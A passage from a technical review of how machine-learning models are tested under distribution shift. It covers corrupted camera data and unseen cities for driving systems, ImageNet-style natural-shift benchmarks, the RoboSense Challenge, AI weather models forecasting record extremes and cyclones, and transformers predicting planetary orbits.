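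| Base model | Clean | Seen in training, without RESBev | Seen in training, with RESBev | Unseen, without RESBev | Unseen, with RESBev |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSS | 33.0 | 10.0 | 29.0 | 9.2 | 28.8 |
| BEVFormer | 46.7 | 23.4 | 38.8 | 24.6 | 39.5 |

RESBev helped as much with unseen degradations as with familiar ones, but some of the unseen ones resemble the familiar ones. Darkness and excess brightness both multiply the pixel values by a constant, and blank cameras and lost frames both remove a current view.

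The scores also barely change when more cameras fail. With RESBev, LSS scored 28.4 when one of its six cameras was blank and 28.3 when four were. In a separate test, the prediction from the previous frame scored 26.7 on its own, and adding the current images raised this to only 29.0. RESBev may therefore be relying mostly on earlier frames. It does not just reuse one clean frame, because its score fell by only about 2% over 50 consecutive degraded frames. Still, Zhuo and colleagues acknowledge that the prediction cannot anticipate a car that suddenly enters the scene, so a driving team should score newly visible vehicles separately.

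### Unrealistic severities and single faults

The severity numbers in these tests often have no clear physical meaning. Priyadershi and Frtunikj used fog values of 0.3 and 0.7, which they equate with visibilities of about 500 and 100 metres. Zhuo and colleagues used 0.3, 1.2 and 1.5 without giving visibilities. Neither set can be the attenuation coefficient *β* per metre, because even 0.3 would mean a visibility of 10 metres. RoboDriveBench uses unrelated scales for camera fog and lidar fog, so a test may simulate different amounts of fog for the two sensors.

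An average score across severity levels also depends on how the researchers spaced the levels. Zhuo and colleagues simulated darkness by multiplying brightness by 0.85, 0.325 and 0.3. The last two levels are almost the same, so the average mostly reflects performance on very dark images. Even with well-spaced levels, a plain average gives dense fog the same weight as haze, regardless of how common each is. To estimate performance on the road, developers have to weight each level by how often the car will encounter it. To set a safe limit, they need to know the severity at which the detector starts to fail.

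*DRIVE-C* (Aher, 2026) records the parameters used to degrade each clip, which makes the settings easier to inspect. The dataset applies 12 degradations, including rain, glare, defocus and image compression, at five severities to ten short clips filmed in Michigan. Each of the 600 resulting clips is aligned pixel by pixel with its clean original.

DRIVE-C doesn't yet show how much any degradation harms driving, because it has no object labels and Aher reports no detection results. Each clip has a "sensor health" score, but Aher calculated it from the severity and a weight for each degradation, so the score isn't independent evidence that level 3 fog is as harmful as level 3 blur. A team could label the vehicles in the 1,280 clean frames and reuse those labels on all 76,800 degraded ones. The clips would still cover only ten scenes from two days of filming.

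All four driving tests apply one type of fault at a time, while real faults often occur together. Suppose fog leaves 22% of a car's contrast and a film of water on the lens halves the contrast. Together they leave 11%, so a detector that needs 15% would pass both single-fault tests but miss the car when the faults coincide. The 12 degradations in DRIVE-C form 66 pairs, or 1,650 combinations with five severities each. The team can start with pairs that share a cause, such as rain with a wet lens, or darkness with noise and motion blur.

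### From synthetic to natural changes

Even a realistic corruption test covers only the changes its designers chose. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) examined whether robustness to such changes carries over to other changes by testing 204 ImageNet classifiers under 213 conditions. Some conditions used artificially altered images, and others used unaltered images from different sources, such as newly collected photographs, pictures of everyday objects in varied scenes, and video frames.

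Robustness to artificial changes often carried over little or not at all to natural ones. Taori and colleagues measured this by effective robustness, which excludes the gain expected from higher accuracy alone. Training on larger and more varied datasets was the main thing that helped with several natural changes, but it closed only a small part of the gap, and some models trained on far more data gained nothing.

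The finding has exceptions. Classifiers trained to resist small deliberate alterations were more consistent across neighbouring video frames than their ordinary accuracy predicted, although this training often lowered their overall accuracy. Taori and colleagues also mention that DeepAugment, which trains on artificially distorted images, improved results on ImageNet-R, a collection of paintings, sculptures and other renditions. Training on synthetic changes can therefore help with some natural ones, but developers can't assume that it will.

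The study's scope is also limited, because its natural changes were mostly differences in how people collected the images. A classifier that works on simulated fog but fails on unusual photographs may still work in real fog. The results therefore don't rule out using simulated fog to predict performance in real fog, but they are good evidence against using it to measure general robustness.

Newer training data have made these tests harder to interpret. Li and colleagues found images with noise, blur, weather effects and compression like ImageNet-C's in LAION, a huge collection of web images. A model trained on LAION may do well on ImageNet-C because its training data included similar distortions. The researchers designed their own six distortions to be rare even on the web. The performance of the 58 vision models they tested varied much more on these than on ImageNet-C, and the best models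 matched or beat the best of 19 human participants on most of the six. This is evidence that the best models can handle some unfamiliar images, and that their gains do not come only from training on the test's corruptions.

Turning images into mosaics can test how a model handles unfamiliar input, but cars don't encounter mosaics on the road. A test of a known hazard, such as fog, has to resemble that hazard, even if the training data already contain it. A team can check simulated fog by recording the same road in clear air and in real fog of measured visibility, then adding simulated fog of that visibility to the clear recording. If the detector misses many more cars in the real fog, the simulation is too easy, and any visibility limit based on it is too lenient.

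## Testing in new places, weather and hardware

Real recordings from a new city, season or vehicle avoid the main weakness of simulated corruption, because nobody has to guess what the change looks like. But many things change at once in these recordings, so it is harder to tell which one caused a drop in the score.

### Holding out whole groups

Holding out whole cities, seasons, vehicles or hospitals can expose hidden regularities in the training data, and it also gives an estimate of how the model will perform somewhere new. Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *WILDS*, a collection of ten datasets for such tests, describe all data as a mixture of groups:

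*P* = Σ *q*ₐ*P*ₐ and *Q* = Σ *r*ₐ*P*ₐ

where *P*ₐ is the distribution of data within group *a*, *q*ₐ is the group's share of the training data, and *r*ₐ is its share in use. If *q*ₐ is zero for a city where the cars will drive, the team needs a held-out test. If the group is in the training data but rare, as night driving often is, the team needs a separate score for it.

A low score on a new group may only mean that the group is harder. To find out, the team can train two models on equal amounts of data, one with the group and one without, and test both on scenes that neither has seen. Suppose the results for winter are:

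| Training data | Summer accuracy | Winter accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| All seasons | 96% | 90% |
| No winter recordings | 96% | 78% |

Even the model trained on winter data does 6 points worse in winter, and the other model does another 12 points worse because it wasn't trained on winter data. Collecting winter recordings should therefore recover only those 12 points.

The number of groups, such as cities, also limits what the team can conclude. A million images from one new city are still a sample of one city. With data from five cities, the team can train five models, leaving a different city out each time, and test each model on the city it wasn't trained on to see how much the scores vary. If they range from 70% to 90%, the average is a poor guide to performance in a sixth city.

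### Reporting slices as well as the mean

Suppose a detector finds 99% of the cars in clear frames, which make up 97% of the test set, and 60% in the rest. If every frame has about the same number of cars, the overall recall, meaning the share of cars found, is

0.97 × 99% + 0.03 × 60% = 97.8%

As with the detector behind a wet lens, the average barely reflects the failure. If the fleet moves to a region where 20% of frames are unclear, recall falls to 91.2% even though the detector hasn't changed. The team could predict this drop if it had a separate score for each slice.

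A worst-group score is a model's score on the slice of data where it does worst. In an example from Koh and colleagues, a model that identifies land use from satellite images correctly classifies 55.3% of images from the Americas and 32.8% of those from Africa, so its worst-region accuracy is 32.8%.

Small slices give imprecise scores. For 200 independent images and an accuracy of 95%, the 95% margin of error is

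1.96 × √(0.95 × 0.05 / 200) = 0.03

or about 3 percentage points either way. Reducing it to 1 point takes about 1,800 images. Combinations of conditions run out of data quickly: if 20% of frames are from night and 3% of those show rain, a test set of 10,000 frames has only 60 from rainy nights, with a margin of 5.5 points. Frames from the same drive resemble each other, so the true margins are wider.

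The lowest score among many slices also tends to understate the detector's accuracy on that slice. If a detector's true accuracy is 95% on each of 20 slices of 200 images each, its lowest measured score will typically be about 92%. The team should choose its slices before looking at the results and confirm any low score on new recordings.

### ImageNetV2, ObjectNet and WILDS

Test data can shift even when researchers carefully try to prevent it. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built a new test set for the ImageNet photograph collection by repeating the original procedure (*Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, 2019). They took images from the same website, uploaded in a similar period, and had online workers check them under the original instructions. Classifiers' accuracy was 11 to 14 percentage points lower on the 10,000 new images, known as ImageNetV2, than on the original test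 set. The best classifier's accuracy fell from 82.9% to 72.2%.

Chance can't explain the drop of over 10 points, because the margin of error was about 1 point. The newest models also lost slightly less than older ones, when they should have lost the most if nearly a decade of tuning against the old test set had inflated the scores. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were a little harder. When they kept only the easiest candidate images, the accuracies almost exactly matched the original ones. A small difference in how people selected photographs was therefore enough to cause the drop.

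ObjectNet deliberately made a much larger change by showing everyday objects in unusual positions and settings. It has 50,000 images of 313 kinds of object, 113 of them shared with ImageNet. The reported drop in accuracy was about 40 to 45%. *ObjectNet Dataset* (2020) criticizes the original test for running classifiers on cluttered scenes with several objects, instead of on the part of the image that showed the labelled one. Some of the drop may therefore come from confusion about which object to name.

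WILDS covers practical tasks, such as finding tumours in tissue samples from a new hospital or identifying animals photographed by a new camera. Standard training gave much lower accuracy on the shifted data in all ten datasets, and existing methods for handling such shifts did not close the gap. But Koh and colleagues chose these datasets because accuracy drops on them, so WILDS can't show how often a new place lowers accuracy. They left out object recognition in driving images from different locations, for example, because accuracy did not drop appreciably.

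### Accuracy on the line

In the ImageNetV2 experiment, a model's score on the old test set predicted its score on the new one quite precisely:

new accuracy = 1.11 × original accuracy − 20.2

with both accuracies in percent. Researchers use such a line to define effective robustness, which is a model's accuracy on shifted data minus the accuracy that the line predicts. For example, suppose two models both score 77.5% on ImageNetV2. One scores 88% on the original test, which predicts 77.5%, so its effective robustness is zero. The other scores 84%, which predicts 73.0%, so its effective robustness is 4.5 points. Both are equally accurate on the new images, but only the second model does better there than its ordinary accuracy would suggest.

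In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) looked for the same pattern elsewhere, using more than 3,000 models. They plotted each model's ordinary accuracy against its accuracy on shifted data, on a scale that stretches values near 0% and 100%, so the step from 98% to 99% is 11 times as long as the step from 50% to 51%. The table gives *R*², the share of the variation in shifted accuracy that a straight line accounts for.

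| Shift | Models | *R*² |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet to ImageNetV2 | 219 | 0.996 |
| Satellite images from later years, worst region | 162 | 0.984 |
| Animal photographs from new cameras, models pretrained on ImageNet | 66 | 0.881 |
| Animal photographs from new cameras, models trained from scratch | 63 | 0.536 |

Changing the network's size, the training time or the amount of training data from the same source mostly moved models along the line relating ordinary accuracy to accuracy under a shift, not above it. This suggests that improving ordinary accuracy reliably improves accuracy under many shifts, though the loss from the shift remains.

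The linear relationship between accuracy on familiar data and accuracy on new data fails in some important cases. Miller and colleagues tested tumour detectors on tissue from a hospital that was not in the training data. Among models that were 95% accurate at the training hospitals, accuracy at the new one ranged from about 50%, which is chance, to 95%. Averaging ten training runs of each model did not remove the spread. Strong random changes to the training images reduced it, but pretraining on ImageNet did not make the relationship more reliable. The relationship was also weak for images with added random noise and for a different split of the animal photographs.

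Sometimes the line slopes downward, meaning that models with higher ordinary accuracy do worse under a shift. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) show in *Accuracy on the wrong line* that noisy data combined with features irrelevant to the task can be enough to cause this. Shortcuts can have the same effect. In the pneumonia study, a stronger link between hospital and disease raised the score at the training hospitals and appeared to lower it in Indiana.

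Even an excellent fit helps little in choosing between two good models, because much of it comes from the difference between very weak and very strong models. The top-ranked model on the original ImageNet test came third on ImageNetV2, and the fourth-ranked model came first. A team therefore has to test its final candidates under the shift it expects.

### Checking that the test is really new

Models trained on huge collections of web images often do much better on unfamiliar kinds of images than their accuracy on familiar ones would predict. CLIP, which learned to match web images with their captions, did far better on the usual tests of robustness than ImageNet-trained models with similar accuracy on ordinary test images. It may have learned more general features, or its training data may have contained images like those in the tests.

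Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues tried to separate these explanations in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (2023). They removed every training image that resembled the test images more closely than ImageNet's own images do, then trained new models on the rest. Accuracy hardly fell, so close matches alone can't explain CLIP's advantage. But the remaining data could still include many images of the same types as the test images, such as paintings or blurred photographs, that didn't closely match any particular test image.

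Li and colleagues, who had found ImageNet-C's distortions in the LAION web collection, also checked how new their own LAION-C images were. They measured each test's distance from LAION in a neural network's internal features. The distance was about 70 for LAION-C and 40 for ImageNet-C. LAION-C was also much harder for models, but difficulty alone is weak evidence of newness because familiar images can be hard too.

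The models tested on LAION-C included two that accept both images and text, OpenAI's GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, and the dataset was a significant challenge for both. These models date from 2024, so their results are a poor guide to the models of 2026. Outside researchers usually can't search a commercial model's training data, so they have to make or collect new images and keep them private until the test is over. ObjectNet's licence forbids anyone to use its images to tune a model, according to *Complementary datasets to COCO for object detection* (2022), but a developer could still collect them from the web by accident.

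Li and colleagues also checked whether people and models made mistakes on the same images. Agreement between people and models ranged from 0 to 0.4, on a scale where 0 means they agree no more than expected by chance and 1 means they err on exactly the same images. A model can therefore match human accuracy and still fail on images that people find easy, which would make it hard for a supervising driver to guess when to take over.

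### Driving on unfamiliar streets

Driving benchmarks can also overstate how well a model handles new places, because the model can remember places from its training data. *Localization Is All You Evaluate* showed this for models that draw road maps. *Don't Test Where You Trained* (Poh, Rösch and Stiller, 2026) examined models that plan the car's path. In NAVSIMv1, a standard benchmark recorded in Singapore, Boston, Pittsburgh and Las Vegas, 89.6% of test scenes lie within 4 metres of a training scene. The researchers made a new training and test split in which only 0.2% do.

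They trained each planner on the original split and again on the separated one, and compared the two versions on the same 7,941 scenes. Neither training set contained these scenes, but the original one usually included other scenes from the same places. The score is out of 100 and falls to zero if, for example, the planned path leaves the road.

| Planner | Original split | Separated split | Loss |
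|---|---|---|---|
| DiffusionDrive (cameras and lidar) | 87.5 | 81.4 | 6.1 |
| LTF (cameras) | 81.0 | 77.2 | 3.8 |
| DrivoR (cameras) | 93.2 | 89.7 | 3.4 |
| Ego-MLP (own motion only) | 64.3 | 62.8 | 1.5 |

Ego-MLP can't recognise a place, so its loss gives a rough idea of how much the other differences between the training sets matter. For DiffusionDrive, the gap was 6.9 points where the original training data included a drive past the same spot in the same direction, and only 0.7 points elsewhere. This is strong evidence that memory of the place raised the score.

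DiffusionDrive scored zero on 5.4% of scenes after training on the original split and on 10.6% after training on the separated one. Complete failures therefore almost doubled, a larger change than the mean score suggests.

Poh and colleagues also show why both versions should be tested on the same scenes. When they scored each version of LTF on its own split's test set, the loss was only 0.3 points, because the two test sets had different mixes of scenes.

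Holding out a city gave a larger drop. When Poh and colleagues removed Pittsburgh from the original training data, DiffusionDrive and LTF each lost about 11 points on Pittsburgh scenes and less than 1 point in the other cities. Ego-MLP lost 3.3 points in Pittsburgh. An August 2026 study by Löwens, Funke and Condurache had found no drop for DrivoR after removing the same city. Its test included scenes that software had redrawn from positions off the recorded path, while Poh and colleagues used only recorded scenes. DrivoR also lost points on the separated split, so the type of scene is a more likely explanation for the different results than the choice of planner. It is still unclear whether memory helps on redrawn scenes.

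In *Coordinating Perception and Planning for Test-Time Adaptation in End-to-End Driving* (2026), researchers trained a planner called SparseDrive only on Boston data from nuScenes and tested it in three districts of Singapore, where people drive on the left.

| Test location | Path error | Collisions |
|---|---|---|
| Boston | 0.61 m | 0.01% |
| Holland Village | 1.32 m | 0.51% |
| One-North | 1.06 m | 0.45% |
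| Queenstown | 1.08 m | 0.10% |

Path error was similar in One-North and Queenstown, but collisions were over four times as frequent in One-North. A single score for Singapore would have hidden this difference. The comparison doesn't include a planner trained on Singapore data, so it can't show how much of the error came from unfamiliar streets and how much from difficult ones. *CityGen* (2026) proposes the reverse test, training on Singapore and testing on Boston, with a model trained on both cities as an approximate upper limit. If that model has trained on the same Boston streets used in the test, the limit will be higher because the model has memorized them.

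These tests compare places and don't isolate the effect of weather. To isolate it, a team can drive the same route in dry weather and in rain, at the same time of day and with the same car. If the team keeps the whole route out of the training data, the model can't benefit from having trained on those streets in either condition.

### The RoboSense Challenge 2025

New hardware was a large part of the RoboSense Challenge, a competition held with the 2025 IROS robotics conference. Kong, Xie and colleagues (2026) report in *The RoboSense Challenge* that 143 teams from 85 institutions registered. The competition had five tracks, each with its own scoring method, so scores are comparable only within a row.

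| Track | Task and shift | Baseline | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Driving with language | Answer questions about driving scenes when camera images are degraded | 43.5 | 61.0 |
| 2. Social navigation | Guide a robot through unfamiliar simulated buildings among moving people | 62.5 | 70.2 |
| 3. Sensor placement | Detect objects with lidars mounted in new positions, in simulation | 60.5 | 78.4 |
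| 4. Drone navigation | Find the aerial image that matches a written description, in unfamiliar scenes | 37.3 | 49.8 |
| 5. Cross-platform detection | Detect cars and people from a four-legged robot after training on labelled data from cars | 45.1 | 58.5 |

The winner of Track 5 beat the baseline by either 13 or 24 points, depending on which baseline score is correct. The leaderboard lists 45.1, but elsewhere Kong and colleagues report 28.5 for cars and 41.5 for pedestrians, an average of 35.0.

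Some of the total scores also hide serious weaknesses. Track 1 tested vision-language models, which take images and text as input. The winning entry used InternVL3-8B, an open model, and beat the baseline, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, by 17.5 points overall. But on multiple-choice questions about what the cameras showed, it scored 53.1% in the final phase, compared with 78.6% for the baseline. The percentages are consistent with a set of 98 questions, and with that many, chance is unlikely to explain so large a gap.

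In Track 2, the total score combined the share of successful trips, the efficiency of the route and the time spent at least half a metre from people, but did not directly count collisions. The winning robot hit someone in 32.4% of its runs, down from 39.2% for the baseline, so its better score doesn't mean it is safe to use near people.

Kong and colleagues conclude that changes to training often helped more than small changes to the network's architecture. Several results support this. In Track 2, one prize-winning team changed only the rewards and penalties used in training and finished within a point of the winner. In Track 3, the runner-up kept the baseline network but combined several consecutive lidar scans, trained on a mixture of sensor positions and averaged predictions from altered copies of each input. The team reported these scores:

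| Lidar position | Baseline | Runner-up's method |
|---|---|---|
| Same as in training | 87.9 | 90.4 |
| Changed | 63.0 | 74.6 |

The method helped much more when the lidar had moved, so most of its benefit was specific to the shift. Another Track 3 team tested two of these steps separately. Combining scans raised its score from 60.5 to 72.9, and adding varied training positions raised it only to 74.3. The denser data from combined scans may therefore have helped more than the varied positions.

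The Track 3 winner did change the network's input. For objects within 30 metres, it replaced the lidar points' absolute coordinates with the centre and spread of each small cluster of points. This kept the network from relying on where objects usually appear relative to the sensor. The competition results show that better training can help a great deal. They don't show how much of the improvement came from training alone, because teams changed several things at once and some used much larger models than the baseline.

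The organisers also observe that shifts often compound in practice, but the tracks mostly tested them separately, as the corruption tests did. A team can measure the effect by comparing the drop in score when two shifts occur together to the sum of the drops from each shift alone. Suppose a detector scores 90 normally, 80 with a moved lidar and 75 in heavy rain. If the drops add up, it will score 65 with both. A score of 40 would mean the combination lowers the score by another 25 points.

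## Testing learned models of physical processes

A model that learns from records to predict a physical system can meet the same shifts as a detector. The system may also enter a state more extreme than any on record, which researchers can't test by collecting data in a new place. Much of the best evidence comes from weather forecasting, because it has decades of records and excellent physics-based models for comparison.

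### How a model learns from past weather

A numerical weather model divides the atmosphere into cells and solves equations for how air, heat and moisture move between them. A learned model replaces the equations with a neural network. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, describe one such model, FourCastNet, as

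*x*(*t* + Δ*t*) = *M*(*x*(*t*), *θ*)

where *x*(*t*) is the state of the atmosphere at time *t*, *θ* stands for the network's adjustable numbers, and Δ*t* is six hours. Training adjusts *θ* until the output is close to the recorded state six hours later. For a five-day forecast, the network takes its own output as the next input 20 times, so early errors carry forward.

The training records usually come from ERA5, a reanalysis by the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). A reanalysis reconstructs past weather by combining observations with a physics model. For a single temperature, the combination works roughly like this:

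*a* = *b* + *K*(*o* − *b*), with *K* = *σ*ᵦ² / (*σ*ᵦ² + *σ*ₒ²)

Here *b* is the physics model's short forecast, *o* is the observation, *a* is the value entered in the record, and the two *σ*s are the typical errors of the forecast and the observation. If the forecast is 20°C with a typical error of 1 degree, and a thermometer reads 23°C with a typical error of 0.5 degrees, *K* is 0.8 and the record becomes 22.4°C. Where there is no instrument, the record keeps the forecast's 20°C.

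Forecasts from a network trained on such records depend on the assumption that future weather will stay within the range of the training years, which were 1979 to 2015 for FourCastNet. They also depend on a certain set of instruments, because a new satellite or a closed weather station changes the estimated starting state even if the weather is the same.

Relying on ERA5 also assumes that its grid is fine enough to capture the weather being forecast. Its points are 0.25 degrees apart, or about 28 kilometres from north to south, but a tropical cyclone's strongest winds can occupy a narrower ring. Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, note that ERA5 underestimates cyclones' maximum winds. A network that reproduced ERA5 perfectly would therefore underestimate them too.

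Assumptions about how the data were processed are the easiest to overlook. Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026) point out in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* that ERA5's state for midnight or noon UTC includes observations from up to nine hours later. The starting states for ECMWF's operational forecasts include observations from at most three hours later. A model whose test forecasts start from ERA5 therefore has information that a forecaster would not have at that time.

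Despite these assumptions, learned models are very good on average. Zhang and colleagues tested three of them on 2020 weather over land, comparing them with HRES, ECMWF's high-resolution numerical forecast. Two predicted temperature more accurately than HRES at most lead times (the time between the start of a forecast and the moment it describes), and all three predicted wind speed more accurately at nearly all lead times. According to Sun and colleagues, such models also run 10,000 to 100,000 times faster than numerical ones.

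### Removing the strongest cyclones from training

A model's average skill is a poor guide to how well it forecasts storms stronger than any in its training data. Sun and colleagues tested this by removing strong tropical cyclones from FourCastNet's training data. They made five training sets and trained five networks on each, from different random starting values. They measured a storm's strength by its lowest sea-level pressure in hectopascals (hPa), where lower means stronger.

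| Training set | What the researchers removed | Forecasts of Category 5 cyclones |
|---|---|---|
| Full | Nothing | Strengthened fairly well, though not quite enough |
| Random | A random 25% of samples, but no strong cyclones | About as good as Full |
| No strong cyclones | Every sample with tropical pressure below 988 hPa, also 25% | Pressure barely fell below 980 hPa |
| None in the Western Pacific | Such samples in that ocean basin only | Well below 970 hPa for many storms there |
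| None in the North Atlantic | Such samples in that ocean basin only | Well below 970 hPa for many storms there |

The cutoff of 988 hPa removes roughly Categories 3 to 5, the strongest on the usual scale. The test used 20 storms from 2018 to 2023 whose pressure fell below 970 hPa in ERA5, a level the researchers treat as Category 5.

When a forecast began with a storm stronger than any in their training data, the networks trained without strong cyclones predicted that it would weaken. No forecast reached the lowest pressure that actually occurred. A few fell to 970 hPa, but only because the calculation had become unstable. The failure was dangerous because the output gave no sign that a forecast was unreliable, so a forecaster would have expected a moderate storm.

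The comparison with the random set rules out the smaller amount of data as the cause. The problem would not have shown up in the usual scores, because the Full, Random and no-strong-cyclone networks had similar errors on global weather and weaker cyclones.

Removing strong cyclones from one basin did much less harm. The networks could partly apply what they learned from strong storms in one ocean to storms in another, although for the Western Pacific they matched the full version on only 3 of 13 storms. The North Atlantic test was easier because that basin accounted for only about 9% of the removed material, compared with about half for the Western Pacific.

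The failing networks had trained on storms outside the tropics with equally low pressure, but this did not help them with tropical cyclones. Storms outside the tropics get their energy from contrasts between warm and cold air, while tropical cyclones get theirs from condensing moisture and have their strongest winds near the centre. To judge whether an event is new to a model, a team has to check whether the training data contains a similar physical process of similar strength.

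Sun and colleagues also checked a physical relationship. Above the lowest layer of air, the wind in a tropical cyclone approximately satisfies

*g* ∂*Z*/∂*r* = *V*²/*r* + *fV*

where *V* is the wind speed around the centre, *r* is the distance from the centre, *Z* is the height of a surface of constant pressure, *g* is gravity and *f* describes the effect of the Earth's rotation. With a wind of 50 metres per second 50 kilometres from the centre, and a typical tropical *f* of 0.00005 per second, this surface has to rise about 5.4 metres per kilometre outwards.

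ERA5 satisfies the relationship, but FourCastNet's forecasts did not within about 200 kilometres of the centre, even when the model was trained on the full dataset. The version trained on the full dataset still forecast the storms' strength far better than the version trained without strong cyclones, so violating the relationship does not explain why the second version failed to extrapolate.

The experiment covers one older model and one kind of storm. Sun and colleagues expect other learned weather models to fail in the same way because they learn similarly, but the experiment did not test this.

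### Record heat, and a dispute over how to score it

Zhang and colleagues tested more models without retraining any. For each grid cell and calendar month, they took the highest and lowest temperatures and the strongest wind in ERA5 from 1979 to 2017. They collected every later value that broke one of these records. In 2020 there were 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records over land. These counts include many neighbouring cells that broke records during the same event.

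The ranking reversed on these records, with HRES having smaller errors than GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and Fuxi for heat, cold and wind at almost all lead times. The learned models forecast too few records and underestimated their intensity, and the error grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the weather broke the record. The results for 2018 were similar.

Scoring a model only on cases where a record occurred can reward it for predicting extremes too often. Zhang and colleagues therefore also counted false alarms, and separately compared cases where both GraphCast and HRES had forecast a record. HRES still did better than GraphCast.

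Wessel, Spuler and colleagues objected in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* (October 2026) that the comparison was unfair. The learned models in that comparison produce a single forecast and are trained to minimise squared error, which favours the average of the possible outcomes. Suppose there is a 70% chance of 36°C and a 30% chance of 42°C, and the existing record is 40°C. The average is 37.8°C, so a perfectly trained model would not forecast a new record. HRES simulates one possible course of the weather, so it can forecast 42°C.

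Averaging may not explain the whole result. The gap was largest at short lead times, when the future is least uncertain and the average should be close to the likely outcomes. The comparison may have somewhat favored HRES at those lead times, because HRES was scored against ECMWF's own starting states, which come from the same physics model.

Wessel and colleagues avoided the problem by comparing ensembles, sets of forecasts that represent the range of possible outcomes. They tested two learned ensembles, WeatherGen and WeatherNext 2, against ECMWF's numerical ensemble for temperatures over land in 2022. They also included a statistically corrected version of the numerical ensemble, since weather services usually correct raw forecasts. The Brier score in the table is the average squared difference between the forecast probability of a record and the outcome, which is 1 if the record occurred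 and 0 if it didn't.

| Ensemble | Improvement in Brier score for heat records, three days ahead | Heat records hotter than every forecast in the ensemble |
|---|---|---|
| Numerical, raw | | 39–45% |
| Numerical, corrected | 14% | 9–16% |
| WeatherGen | 21% | 11–21% |
| WeatherNext 2 | 24% | 9–17% |

The learned ensembles clearly beat the raw one, but the corrected ensemble missed about as few records as they did. A study that compared the learned models only with the raw ensemble would have credited them with an advantage that a simple correction also provides. However, the correction made the ensemble forecast records about 39% more often than they occurred, while WeatherNext 2 forecast them at nearly the right rate.

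The choice of reference data also affected the results, because each learned model had picked up the peculiarities of the data it trained on. ERA5 contained 622,799 heat records for 2022 and ECMWF's operational data contained 795,818, but only 317,268 were in both. The table uses the operational data, on which the two learned models had also trained. When scored against ERA5, the raw numerical ensemble had the better Brier score for records three days ahead. An earlier version of GenCast, the model behind WeatherGen, had trained only on ERA5 and showed the reverse pattern for 2020, beating the numerical ensemble against ERA5 but coming last against the operational data.

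Thermometer readings are a more independent check, although both datasets also use them. At 5,778 weather stations, WeatherNext 2 improved the Brier score for records by 10% three days ahead and 19% three and a half days ahead. This is good evidence that the newest learned ensembles forecast record heat better than ECMWF's 2022 ensemble did.

The results of Wessel and colleagues are compatible with the cyclone experiment. A temperature that breaks the record in London may be ordinary in Madrid, so a model can forecast it using what it learned elsewhere. FourCastNet partly did this between oceans, but Sun and colleagues had removed strong tropical cyclones everywhere, which left no examples from other regions to learn from. Wessel and colleagues acknowledge that their results don't rule out a weakness in extrapolating beyond the training data, and they tested only one variable in one year.

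For cyclones, newer models have improved more on position than on strength. Chalumeau and colleagues compared forecasts for 41 storms in 2025. WeatherNext 2 gave a higher probability to the storm's true position than ECMWF's numerical ensemble did for about 90% of them, and WeatherGen did so for 78%. Both models underestimated peak winds, while ECMWF's ensemble stayed within 10% of the reference on average. The two models' wind speeds resembled those in ERA5, their first training data, even though both were later trained on ECMWF's sharper operational data. This suggests that ERA5 still influences their forecasts, but the researchers did not retrain the models to check. They also did not remove strong storms from the training data, so the study can't show whether newer models would pass the test that FourCastNet failed.

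### Predicting orbits without the law of gravity

A model that had learned the laws behind its data might extrapolate safely. Vafa, Chang and colleagues tested this in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025) using planetary motion, where the law is known. They trained a transformer, the kind of network behind language models, on 10 million simulated solar systems. It predicted the planets' next positions almost perfectly, with an *R*² above 0.9999.

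They then examined how the model extrapolated from a little new data, a method they call an inductive bias probe. The researchers first specify the state that the true law depends on, here the planets' masses, relative positions and relative velocities. They create many small datasets in which the correct output is some function of that state, train a copy of the model further on each, and compare the copies' outputs for new inputs. For a problem with a limited number of states and yes-or-no outputs, the probe gives two scores:

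- the probability that two inputs in the same state get the same output
- one minus the probability that two inputs in different states get the same output

A model that works from the true state should score high on both measures. The orbit model did poorly on a version of the probe for continuous quantities, often giving similar outputs for orbits in very different states and different outputs for orbits in nearly the same state.

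Vafa and colleagues also trained the model further to predict the gravitational force on each planet, which is proportional to *m*₁*m*₂/*r*² under Newton's law. They then used software to search for the formula that best described the model's answers. The search produced a different wrong formula for each of five samples of solar systems. One was *F* ∝ cos(cos(2.19*m*₁)), which doesn't involve distance. The search found the correct law each time for a comparison model that received the true state as input.

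Experiments with the board game Othello suggest that such a model instead learns what its original task requires. When the researchers trained a model further to reconstruct the board from a list of moves, the board it produced was often wrong but still had the right set of legal next moves.

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) replied in *From Kepler to Newton*, tracing the orbit result to two design choices. The first was dividing each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treating every bin as a separate word. Neighbouring bins began training with unrelated random values, and even after 20 billion training tokens the network had learned only roughly which bins were close together. Without accurate distances, it couldn't compute the force. Liu and colleagues used continuous coordinates instead, and added noise to the training inputs to stop errors from building up.

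The second choice was how many past positions the network received. For a short time step, Newton's law gives approximately

*r*(*t* + Δ*t*) = 2*r*(*t*) − *r*(*t* − Δ*t*) + *a*(*t*)Δ*t*²

where *r* is the planet's position and *a* is its acceleration due to gravity. A network that receives only the last two positions therefore has to work out the acceleration. One that receives 100 positions can fit an ellipse to them and continue the curve. Liu and colleagues measured how accurately they could read each quantity from inside the network, again as an *R*².

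| Past positions | Gravitational force | Shape of the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | 0.998 |

The network with 100 positions predicted orbits more accurately but represented the force less precisely. Anyone choosing the model with the lowest error would have chosen the one that fitted a curve. The difference would matter if a spacecraft fired its engine, because its earlier positions would no longer lie on its new orbit.

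Liu and colleagues speculate that the force-based network would cope better with such unfamiliar cases. Their measurements show that the force can be read from the network. It would be stronger evidence if the network used the force in new tasks, which the probe by Vafa and colleagues could test. They also chose the two-position limit because they already knew the law. A team studying a less familiar process would have to guess how much history is enough.

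### Video models

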